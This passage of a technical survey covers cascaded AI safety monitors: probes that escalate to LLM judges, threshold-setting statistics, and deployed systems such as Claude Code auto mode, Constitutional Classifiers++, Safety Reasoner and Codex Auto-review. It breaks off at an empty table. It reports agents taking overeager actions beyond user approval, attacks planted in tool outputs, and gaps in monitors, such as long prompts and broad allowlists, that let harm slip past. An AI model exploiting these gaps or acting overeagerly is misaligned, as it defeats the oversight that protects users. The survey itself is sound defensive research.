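This is −0.95 for the wrist report and +1.00 for the tires. The system can't compute it for a new input, because the correct label is unknown, so the researchers trained a second probe to predict it from the same activations. Any input with a predicted value above a threshold goes to the judge. The second probe resembles the small network that Jitkrittum and colleagues trained on a first model's outputs, but it can use any information in the activations.

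The researchers tested this on four of the McKenzie datasets, with probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With Gemma 27B as the judge and a budget of 35% of inputs, the new method beat the median method by 4.0 points in AUROC and 2.8 points in accuracy. The new method can also decide on each input as it arrives, whereas the median method needs a whole batch, and it stops escalating when further calls to the judge no longer help. When the judge was a weaker model than the probe, only a few inputs were worth escalating, and they were hard to find.

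The method needs the judge's scores on a set of labelled examples (1,380 here), and a developer who changes the judge must retrain the second probe. These test sets were also balanced, so the size of the gain is uncertain on traffic where harm is rare.

A monitor can also measure uncertainty from a series of scores. *D²-Monitor* (2026) describes a monitor for diffusion language models, which write text by refining it over many steps. A linear probe scores every step, and the system counts the scores close to the decision boundary. If there are only a few, the linear probe decides by majority vote. Otherwise a larger probe decides, so this cascade has no language-model judge.

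### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. When the probe's score falls between their cascade's two thresholds, a prompted Gemini model gives a yes-or-no verdict, which replaces the score instead of being averaged with it.

To choose thresholds, they combined the error rates on several datasets into one number:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) ÷ Σ weights

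The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. These weights apply to error rates, not to individual mistakes. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The table compares the probe that the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tests with short prompts or conversations.

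| Test data | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Direct attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
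| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Each monitor is clearly better on some kinds of input, which suggests that combining them in a cascade could help. Over all the test data, including long prompts, the weighted error was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash.

This ranking depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the work, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the same type of probe had a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash. The lower weight led to a stricter threshold, which gave the probe fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts (0.2% instead of 0.7%) but more misses on direct attacks (16.7% instead of 8.6%). Flash returned only verdicts, so it had no threshold to adjust.

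### Choosing the two thresholds

The simplest escalation band is symmetric around t, the threshold the probe would use alone. The developer escalates every score between t − δ and t + δ, and a larger δ sends more cases to the judge. But the probe may become reliable much closer to t on one side than on the other, and the two kinds of error have different weights, so Kramár and colleagues also let the two thresholds move independently. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with a result for classifiers that have a separate threshold for each class. At the optimum, the chance of error right at the threshold is the same for every class, except for classes so easy that the small model should always decide them or so hard that it never should. Equal chances of error will usually put the two thresholds at different distances from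 t.

Trying every pair of thresholds would be slow on a large dataset, but there is a shortcut. It starts with the judge deciding everything and then hands inputs to the probe from the two ends of the ranking. Inputs from the bottom become "allow" and inputs from the top become "flag". For each input, the change in error is

added error = loss if the probe decides − loss if the judge decides

The added error can be negative, since the probe is sometimes right where the judge is wrong. Taking inputs from the bottom of the score range doesn't change the error added at the top, so the procedure can draw a separate curve for each end, showing the error added for each number of judge calls saved. It then keeps taking inputs from whichever end adds less error per call saved. If the next 100 inputs would add 0.1 points of error at the bottom and 0.4 at the top, it takes the bottom ones. Apart from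 sorting the scores, this needs only one pass through the data.

The result is a list of threshold pairs, each with a cost and an error. To reach a cost and error between those of two pairs, the developer can choose between the pairs at random for each input, as with the operating points on an ROC hull. If one pair escalates 2% of inputs and the next escalates 10%, using the second pair for a random quarter of inputs and the first for the rest escalates 4% on average.

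Choosing randomly between threshold pairs is useful only for meeting a particular budget, because one of the pairs always has the lowest error. It also lets an attacker resend the same prompt until the random choice goes their way, so Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds for defending against misuse.

### Why more use of the judge raised the error

The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. An appendix to the same paper gives the share as about 3%. Kramár and colleagues also report that a probe–Flash cascade beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. If prompts cost about the same to judge, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the one-fiftieth figure probably belongs to a cascade that sends fewer prompts to Flash.

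The error rose again when more than the optimal share of inputs went to the judge. This is more direct evidence for a division of labor than any comparison of ROC curves. Widening the band only moves some inputs from the probe to the judge, so the judge must have had a higher weighted error than the probe on those inputs, even though the judge, Flash, was the better monitor overall.

A likely reason is that very few of the lowest-scoring prompts are attacks, so the judge has almost nothing to catch there but can still raise false alarms. False alarms on ordinary traffic carry the largest weight. The scratch folder in the first section is a similar case.

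The evidence is direct but statistically weak. Most points on the cost curve have overlapping 95% intervals. The researchers also drew the curves by sweeping the thresholds on the test data, and the lowest point of a noisy curve tends to look better than it is. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity, but even two equally good monitors could produce a small dip in the middle of the curve by chance.

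Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe. The team trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Another 100 runs might have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. They ran Flash once with fixed settings, and the only uncertainty they counted for it came from the size of the test sets.

The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's thinking tokens. Pro alone wrongly flagged only 6.7% of the harmless security questions, about half of Flash's rate, but it missed 16.0% of direct attacks, nearly twice Flash's rate. The main weights favor Flash because they count missed attacks more heavily than false alarms on look-alikes. Under the earlier weights, Pro alone was better than Flash alone (0.94% against 1.32%). A developer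 should therefore decide how bad each error is before choosing a judge, rather than assume the bigger model is better.

### Setting thresholds from limited data

A threshold chosen on one dataset usually looks best on that dataset. Kramár and colleagues therefore set the probes' own thresholds on data unlike the test data, to avoid overstating the probes' performance. The ordinary prompts in the validation set didn't involve coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. The test set also included jailbreaks and conversations with several turns, which the validation set lacked. This makes the test results a more believable forecast for live traffic, which will also differ from whatever data the developer has collected, but it doesn't improve the threshold itself.

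The two thresholds need different data. The upper one mostly controls false alarms, so it calls for harmless inputs, which are plentiful. The lower one controls misses and calls for harmful inputs, which are scarce. For the whole cascade,

FPR = share of harmless inputs above the band + share in the band × the judge's FPR there

If 0.05% of harmless inputs score above the band, 2% fall inside it, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of those inside, the system wrongly flags 0.05% + (2% × 5%) = 0.15% of harmless inputs. The system misses the harmful inputs that score below the band and those inside it that the judge clears.

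A simple way to set the upper threshold is to use a quantile of harmless scores. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution, gives the exact rule. With n harmless scores and a limit of α, the threshold is the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is

rank = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 9,999 harmless inputs and a limit of 0.05%, this is the 9,995th-lowest score, which leaves four inputs above it. A new harmless input from the same source then has at most a 0.05% chance of scoring higher.

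That promise holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. For a particular sample, the true rate could well be higher, and for about one sample in twenty it will be above 0.09%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure the rate is below 0.05% has to raise the threshold until only one of the 9,999 inputs scores above it.

Unlabelled traffic can substitute for harmless traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless, but only after someone reads the few dozen highest-scoring inputs and removes the harmful ones. If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 inputs will include about ten harmful ones, and a good probe will give many of them the highest scores. If they aren't removed, the quantile will fall among the harmful inputs, and the probe will block almost nothing by itself.

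### A guarantee for each verdict

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a guarantee for chains of language-model judges. Their judges compare two responses and predict which one people would prefer. Each judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger judge. If the last judge is also unsure, there is no verdict. The thresholds guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

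P(verdict agrees with people | some judge gave a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

The developer needs a few hundred human-labeled pairs to set a threshold (500 in the main experiments). The procedure starts at a very strict threshold and gradually loosens it. At each step, it uses the number of errors so far to compute an upper limit on the true error rate, and it stops before that limit exceeds α. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold at which the judge decides 100 pairs passes with five errors but not with six. If the true error rate were 10%, six or fewer errors would occur by chance about 12% of the time, which is more than δ.

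Geifman and El-Yaniv's method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries. This procedure doesn't need to, because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ. In a chain of several judges, the procedure splits δ equally among them and sets each judge's threshold using the pairs that earlier judges passed on to it.

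The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, provided errors become rarer as confidence rises, but a poor measure leaves many pairs undecided. Jung and colleagues found that judges' token probabilities and stated confidence were both far too high. They instead prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. This reduced GPT-4's average calibration error on one benchmark from 0.22 to 0.10.

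The table gives results over 1,000 random splits of the data. The chain used Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. The alternative used GPT-4 alone, with the loosest threshold at which the observed error on the labelled pairs was below α.

| Task and method | Target agreement | Pairs decided | Runs that met the target | Verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, observed error | 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 100% |
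| Summaries, guaranteed chain | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot answers, observed error | 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 100% |
| Chatbot answers, guaranteed chain | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |

A threshold that just meets the target on the labelled pairs misses it on new ones about half the time. The guaranteed chain met its target in about 91% of runs, as expected with δ at 10%, and decided about as many pairs as a chain without the guarantee. The guarantee also held when the labelled and test pairs came from different chatbots, a fairly mild change.

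The savings depend on how many times each judge runs. With five prompts per pair, the chain for chatbot answers cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prompt per pair, it cost about two thirds as much as asking GPT-4 and still met the target in 90% of runs.

For AI monitoring, this guarantee has the same weakness as Geifman and El-Yaniv's. It limits only the overall share of wrong verdicts, so a developer would still need separate limits for missed harm and false alarms. A monitor also can't leave 40% of its cases undecided, so it needs a default for cases the last judge is unsure about.

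### Later guarantees

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a judge that checks factual answers from memory and, if unsure, searches the web and tries again. They set two thresholds together, comparing all pairs to find the one that decides the most cases within an error limit. With a limit of 20%, one judge could settle about 45% of a set of trivia questions without searching the web.

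Searching this way weakens the guarantee, which strictly holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The more pairs one tries, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a cautious version that divides δ by the number of pairs. This correction raises the minimum number of error-free cases for a 5% limit from 59 to 149 with ten candidates for each threshold (100 pairs), and to 301 with 500 candidates for each. When harmful examples are scarce, a developer should pick a few sensible candidates beforehand instead of searching every value.

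Other recent work extends the same statistics to new kinds of judging. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among the comparisons a judge accepts, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) does so for several judges at once. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses such a guarantee to determine how much of AI agent evaluation a judge can take over.

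Pona and colleagues' method is closer to monitoring because it starts with a safety probe. It can guarantee either that the judge's share of inputs stays within a budget or that overall accuracy stays above a target. It can always meet the budget, if necessary by sending nothing to the judge, but it returns no threshold when it can't guarantee the accuracy target.

### Reward models that ask a judge

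The same division of work is useful when training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the responses of the model being trained, which learns to write responses that score higher. A reward model is fast but often wrong about unfamiliar text, while a reasoning judge is more accurate but too slow to score every response. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its reward model, based on Llama 8B, compares two responses. If the reward model's uncertainty is above a threshold, it passes the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length.

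Uncertainty here means distance from the training data, not a close call. Two responses may be so similar in quality that people disagree about them, and a judge can't do much about that. But if the reward model has seen nothing like them before, a judge with broader knowledge may well help. The model therefore computes the two things separately:

predicted difference in quality = g ÷ u

Here g is the model's raw preference for one response, and u grows as the pair gets further from the training examples. Only u determines whether to call the judge, so a confident preference about unfamiliar text can go to the judge. A rule based on middle scores would accept that preference without calling the judge.

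The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when the judge handles the most uncertain comparisons and when it handles the same number chosen at random.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
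| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Overall, the combination never beat the judge alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, however, it was more accurate than either model separately. It reached 98.3% with 43% of all comparisons escalated, against 95.8% for the reward model and 95.5% for the reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 may have lost some points because it could also declare a tie. Escalating the same number of comparisons at random gave only 95.5%, so the gain came from choosing which comparisons to escalate.

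The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons, so the number of calls understates the time used. On RewardBench, sending 43% of comparisons to the judge took 609 seconds when they were the uncertain ones and 541 seconds when they were chosen at random. Judging every comparison took 1,113 seconds.

The benefit to the trained model was smaller. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 28.1% after training with the reward model alone, 28.5% when the judge also handled a random selection of comparisons, and 29.8% when it handled a similar number chosen for being the most uncertain (18% of the total). Differences this small could easily come from chance in training, though uncertainty-based routing also scored higher on most of the other measures.

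## Systems where the judge reviews only what the fast scorer flags

In several systems that AI companies now run, the fast scorer can clear an input alone, but a slower monitor makes the final decision on every input the scorer flags. This is a screening cascade. A two-threshold cascade also lets the fast scorer block inputs that reach an upper threshold, so a screening cascade amounts to a two-threshold cascade whose upper threshold is too high for any input to reach.

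Paul Viola and Michael Jones made the design well known in 2001 with a face detector. A photograph has a great many places where a face could be, and nearly all of them are empty. Their detector ran a simple test on every place, discarded those that failed, and ran more complex tests only on the rest. Monitoring AI traffic is a similar problem because harm is rare.

### Why the first stage limits recall

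A screening cascade blocks an input only if both monitors flag it, so

recall = r₁ × r₂

FPR = f₁ × f₂

Here r₁ and f₁ are the fast scorer's recall and false positive rate on all traffic, while r₂ and f₂ are the judge's on the inputs that the fast scorer flags. If the fast scorer catches 80% of harmful inputs, the cascade can't catch more than 80%, however good the judge is. The developer therefore gives the fast scorer a loose threshold, which brings r₁ close to 100% but causes many false alarms. These are tolerable because each one sends the input to the judge instead of triggering a refusal. If f₁ is 10% and the judge clears 95% of the false alarms, the cascade's false positive rate is 0.5%.

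Small losses of recall add up in longer chains. If each of ten stages passed on 99% of the harmful inputs it received and 30% of the harmless ones, the whole chain would have a false positive rate of only 0.0006%, but its recall would be 90%.

The cascade works better if the two monitors miss the same harmful inputs but raise false alarms on different harmless ones. Suppose the fast scorer alone would catch 93% of harmful inputs and the judge alone would catch 90%. The cascade catches 90% if the judge also misses everything the fast scorer misses, but only 83% if they never miss the same input.

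### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent in March 2026, and on August 14 made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic describes the checks on each action, which run in this order:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and commands that match narrow rules the user has set.
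2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a filter. This is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version) that says in one token whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the filter says yes, the same model reads the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. This verdict is final.

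The reasoning stage can reuse nearly all the computation the filter used to process the prompt, so most of the extra computation goes to generating text.

The first step could easily undermine the others. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules for allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the filter.

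Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. The explanations are left out because they might persuade the classifier that a deletion was safe, and the outputs because a web page might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve. Showing it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

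When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. A false alarm therefore usually results in one retry.

### What each stage gets wrong

Anthropic reports error rates on three test sets.

| Test set | Type of error | Filter alone | Filter and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
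| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The synthetic cases include pushing code to untrusted servers and hiding passwords in web addresses.

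These figures imply that the judge cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks that the filter had caught.

With only 52 overeager actions, the miss rates are imprecise. A rate of 17% means nine misses, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs. The judge can only add misses, so the direction of the change is certain. But the judge seems to have cleared only five or six of the actions that the filter caught, so its true miss rate on such actions could be from about 5% to 24%. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this test set, which makes the filter look better than it is, and the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

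In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

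Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders. Mistakes about whether the user consented shouldn't matter for these actions. The company also gave the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after a round of such changes and found that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

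### A million actions

To see how the stages work together, suppose an agent takes a million actions that reach the filter, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. This base rate is an assumption, but the other figures use Anthropic's error rates.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the filter checks | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Actions the filter flags | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
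| Actions the judge blocks | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |

The judge reasons about 86,000 actions instead of a million. It removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through 104 additional dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false alarms removed. Ignoring the cost of running the judge, the reasoning stage is therefore worthwhile unless a miss is more than 780 times as bad as a false alarm. It seems worthwhile if a false alarm means one retry and a miss means a lost branch, but it may not be if a missed action could delete a company's production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

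The system misses 170 dangerous actions, 66 because of the filter and 104 because of the judge. A filter that flagged every dangerous action would raise recall from 83% to about 89%, if the judge did as well on the additional cases, while a judge that made no mistakes would raise it to 93%. Anthropic would probably gain more from improving the judge's understanding of consent than from loosening the filter further.

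If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of the blocked actions would be dangerous, rather than 17%. This makes the block rate hard to interpret. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself produce at least one block in 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions. Anthropic presents a similar figure from Gusto, a payroll company where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful.

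### Why reasoning gives few false alarms here

These results seem to conflict with those of Chegini and colleagues, who found that reasoning judges lose much of their recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Auto mode reaches a rate of 0.4% by adding reasoning.

The difference comes from what the judge has to do. Chegini and colleagues had one monitor score every input, then raised its threshold until it flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A reasoning judge does badly at this because many of its false alarms have the same top scores as its correct flags. In auto mode, the filter clears 91.5% of harmless actions, and the judge gives its ordinary verdict on the rest, without a raised threshold. To bring the overall FPR down to 0.4%, the judge needs an FPR of only 4.7% on the actions it reviews.

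In an earlier example, a judge gave its top score to 80 of 100 harmful inputs and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. On its own, the judge had a recall of only 40% at a 1% FPR. Suppose a filter runs first and flags 95 of the harmful inputs and 85 of the harmless ones. If the two monitors err independently, the filter passes on 76 of the judge's 80 catches and only about two of its 20 false alarms. Recall is then 76% at an FPR of about 0.2%.

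The benefit shrinks if the filter and the judge raise false alarms on the same inputs. If ten of the judge's 20 false alarms are on inputs the filter also flags, the combined false positive rate is 1%. If all 20 are, the rate stays at 2%, and the filter saves computation but doesn't reduce false alarms.

Chegini and colleagues' counts fit this explanation. Llama 8B wrongly flagged 453 safe inputs when it reasoned, including 63 that it had cleared when it answered immediately. In a screening cascade, the reasoning judge would never have seen those 63, so 390 false alarms would have remained.

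It's less clear how much of auto mode's improvement comes from the reasoning. The filter's instructions push it toward blocking and the judge's don't, so a second one-token answer with neutral instructions might also have cleared many false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report results for that setup, or the filter's own recall at a 0.4% FPR, which it could measure by setting a threshold on the probability of "yes". The figures therefore show that the pair works well at a strict FPR, but not that a fast scorer alone would have done worse there.

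### Anthropic's cascade against weapons requests

Anthropic uses another screening cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

- The previous generation has one classifier for prompts and another for responses.
- The exchange classifier reads each response together with its prompt. This helps when, for instance, an attacker has told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which makes the response look innocent by itself.
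- The two-stage system runs a small classifier on everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a classifier roughly three times as large.
- The production system runs a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

People competing for rewards of up to $35,000 tried to break each system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

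| System | Relative computation | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The production system uses about one fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its cost at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The source of the savings is easy to see from the cost per input:

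cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

If the larger classifier in the two-stage system uses 1 unit of compute, the smaller one uses about 1/3, so the average is 1/3 + (10% × 1) = 0.43. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this. A probe uses almost no compute, so the production system averages about 5.5% × 1 = 0.055, or one eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. A newer, more efficient large classifier had already cut compute by a factor of three, so part of the 40-fold reduction did not come from cascades.

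The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But at the two-stage system's rate, testers would expect to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find at most one about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would find at most one about 12% of the time. The production system may be the most robust of the four, as its creators conclude, but the counts are too small to establish that. Experts outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

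Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's published rate of 0.38%. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% in the table. The production system refuses slightly more than the two-stage system.

The large classifier is a language model fine-tuned to return a score, and it checks a response while the protected model is still writing it. None of these systems contains a reasoning judge, so the results support screening with a fast scorer but don't show what reasoning would add.

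### Overruling the fast scorer or combining the scores

In auto mode, the judge can overrule the filter completely. The filter's answer determines whether the judge runs and then has no further effect. The production system of Constitutional Classifiers++ instead combines the two scores, both expressed as log odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any response with a final score above 1. If the probe's score is 4, the classifier's score must be below about −2.7 to clear the response. If the probe's score is 1.5, a classifier score below about 0.4 is enough. Combining the scores is therefore the same as giving the classifier a different threshold for each probe score, with higher probe scores requiring lower classifier scores to clear a response.

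Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a fixed set of attacks, a cascade of this type could let through fewer attacks than the external classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the computation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining the scores in a cascade, because the two-stage system both lets its second classifier overrule the first and has a different first stage. A direct test would keep the same probe and change only the final rule.

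The same formula might not work well with a reasoning judge, because a judge's scores are often extreme. A score of 0.0001 has log odds of about −9.2, so with a weight of 0.45 it lowers the final score by 4.1. A probe score of 4 adds only 2.2. The judge's score would decide nearly every disagreement, almost as if the judge could overrule the probe. A developer could cap the size of the judge's log odds, or fit a smaller weight for the judge on labelled data.

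### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI uses an internal reasoning judge, Safety Reasoner, to review content that fast classifiers flag. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall find content about the topic, and Safety Reasoner decides how OpenAI's policy applies to it. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments of how a written policy applied. gpt-oss-safeguard is the public version of the same approach.

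Unlike Anthropic's probe, which is meant to detect harm, these classifiers are meant to detect a topic. A topic is usually easier to recognize than a harmful purpose, so high recall should be easier to reach. But the judge then has to read a lot of harmless material, such as homework questions about viruses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. It runs several fast classifiers, some on the text and some on the model's activations, and escalates a message if any of them flags it. Using several classifiers raises the limit on recall. Two classifiers that each catch 95% of relevant messages would together catch 99.75% if their misses were independent, though the judge would also receive both classifiers' false alarms. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor the response as the model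 writes it. If they flag something, the user sees no new text until a separate check finishes, so a false alarm causes a short delay.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. These results include the models' own refusals, so we can't tell from them how much the monitors contributed.

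Safety Reasoner has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's probe and classifier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's is a maximum, and Safety Reasoner also checks images and video. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and heavy use of the judge, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates the judge on two tests. One counts an answer as correct only if the judge applies several policies correctly to the same content. The other is ToxicChat, a public set of user prompts.

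| Model | Accuracy on several policies | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 76.7% |

Training a judge for the task helps a lot when it has to apply several policies at once, and much less on ToxicChat. Neither test measures recall at a strict false positive rate. Well-trained classifiers can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much. Since the judge's main advantage is that its policy is easy to change, a developer with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may be better off with a trained classifier as the second stage.

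### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI uses fixed rules instead of a scorer as the first stage for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox where it can typically read files, edit the project and run local commands, but not use the network. It needs permission for anything beyond that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that grants or denies permission in place of the user. This reviewer was GPT-5.4 with a low level of reasoning.

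Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, and the reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. In four of the seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user, who would have been interrupted 720 times without the reviewer.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from planted instructions. The 99.3% figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% with destructive deletions and data tampering included, but Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

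These rates correspond to r₂ in the formula for recall. The recall of the whole system could be lower, because harmful actions that the sandbox allows, such as a bad edit to the project's own files, never reach the reviewer. Clever wording might fool a scorer, but it can't get data past a closed network connection. However, the rules can be set too loosely. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, recommends narrow rules for common safe commands, which reduce the reviewer's routine work without allowing such a broad range of commands.

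The reviewer also sees more than auto mode's classifier does. It reads the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts itself. The extra information can help it work out where a file name or job number came from, but also exposes it to planted instructions that Anthropic's design keeps out.

In a direct comparison of the two products commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is little evidence about which monitor is better, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With the monitors off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell by more than two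 thirds with Auto-review on. The attacks were also designed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

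## How new kinds of input and deliberate evasion upset the thresholds

In both kinds of cascade, an input that the fast scorer confidently clears scores below the escalation band and never reaches the judge. The judge can therefore correct the scorer's mistake on a harmful input only when the scorer is unsure and the score falls in the band. Developers choose the band from test data, so it covers the inputs that were hard to score in that data. A new kind of input can score low for reasons that were absent from the test data.

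### Why very long prompts hide attacks from a probe

Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made these by placing a short request, either an attack or an ordinary coding question, before, after or among whole code repositories. They had set the probes' thresholds on short prompts and had trained only one probe in the table on long ones.

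| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
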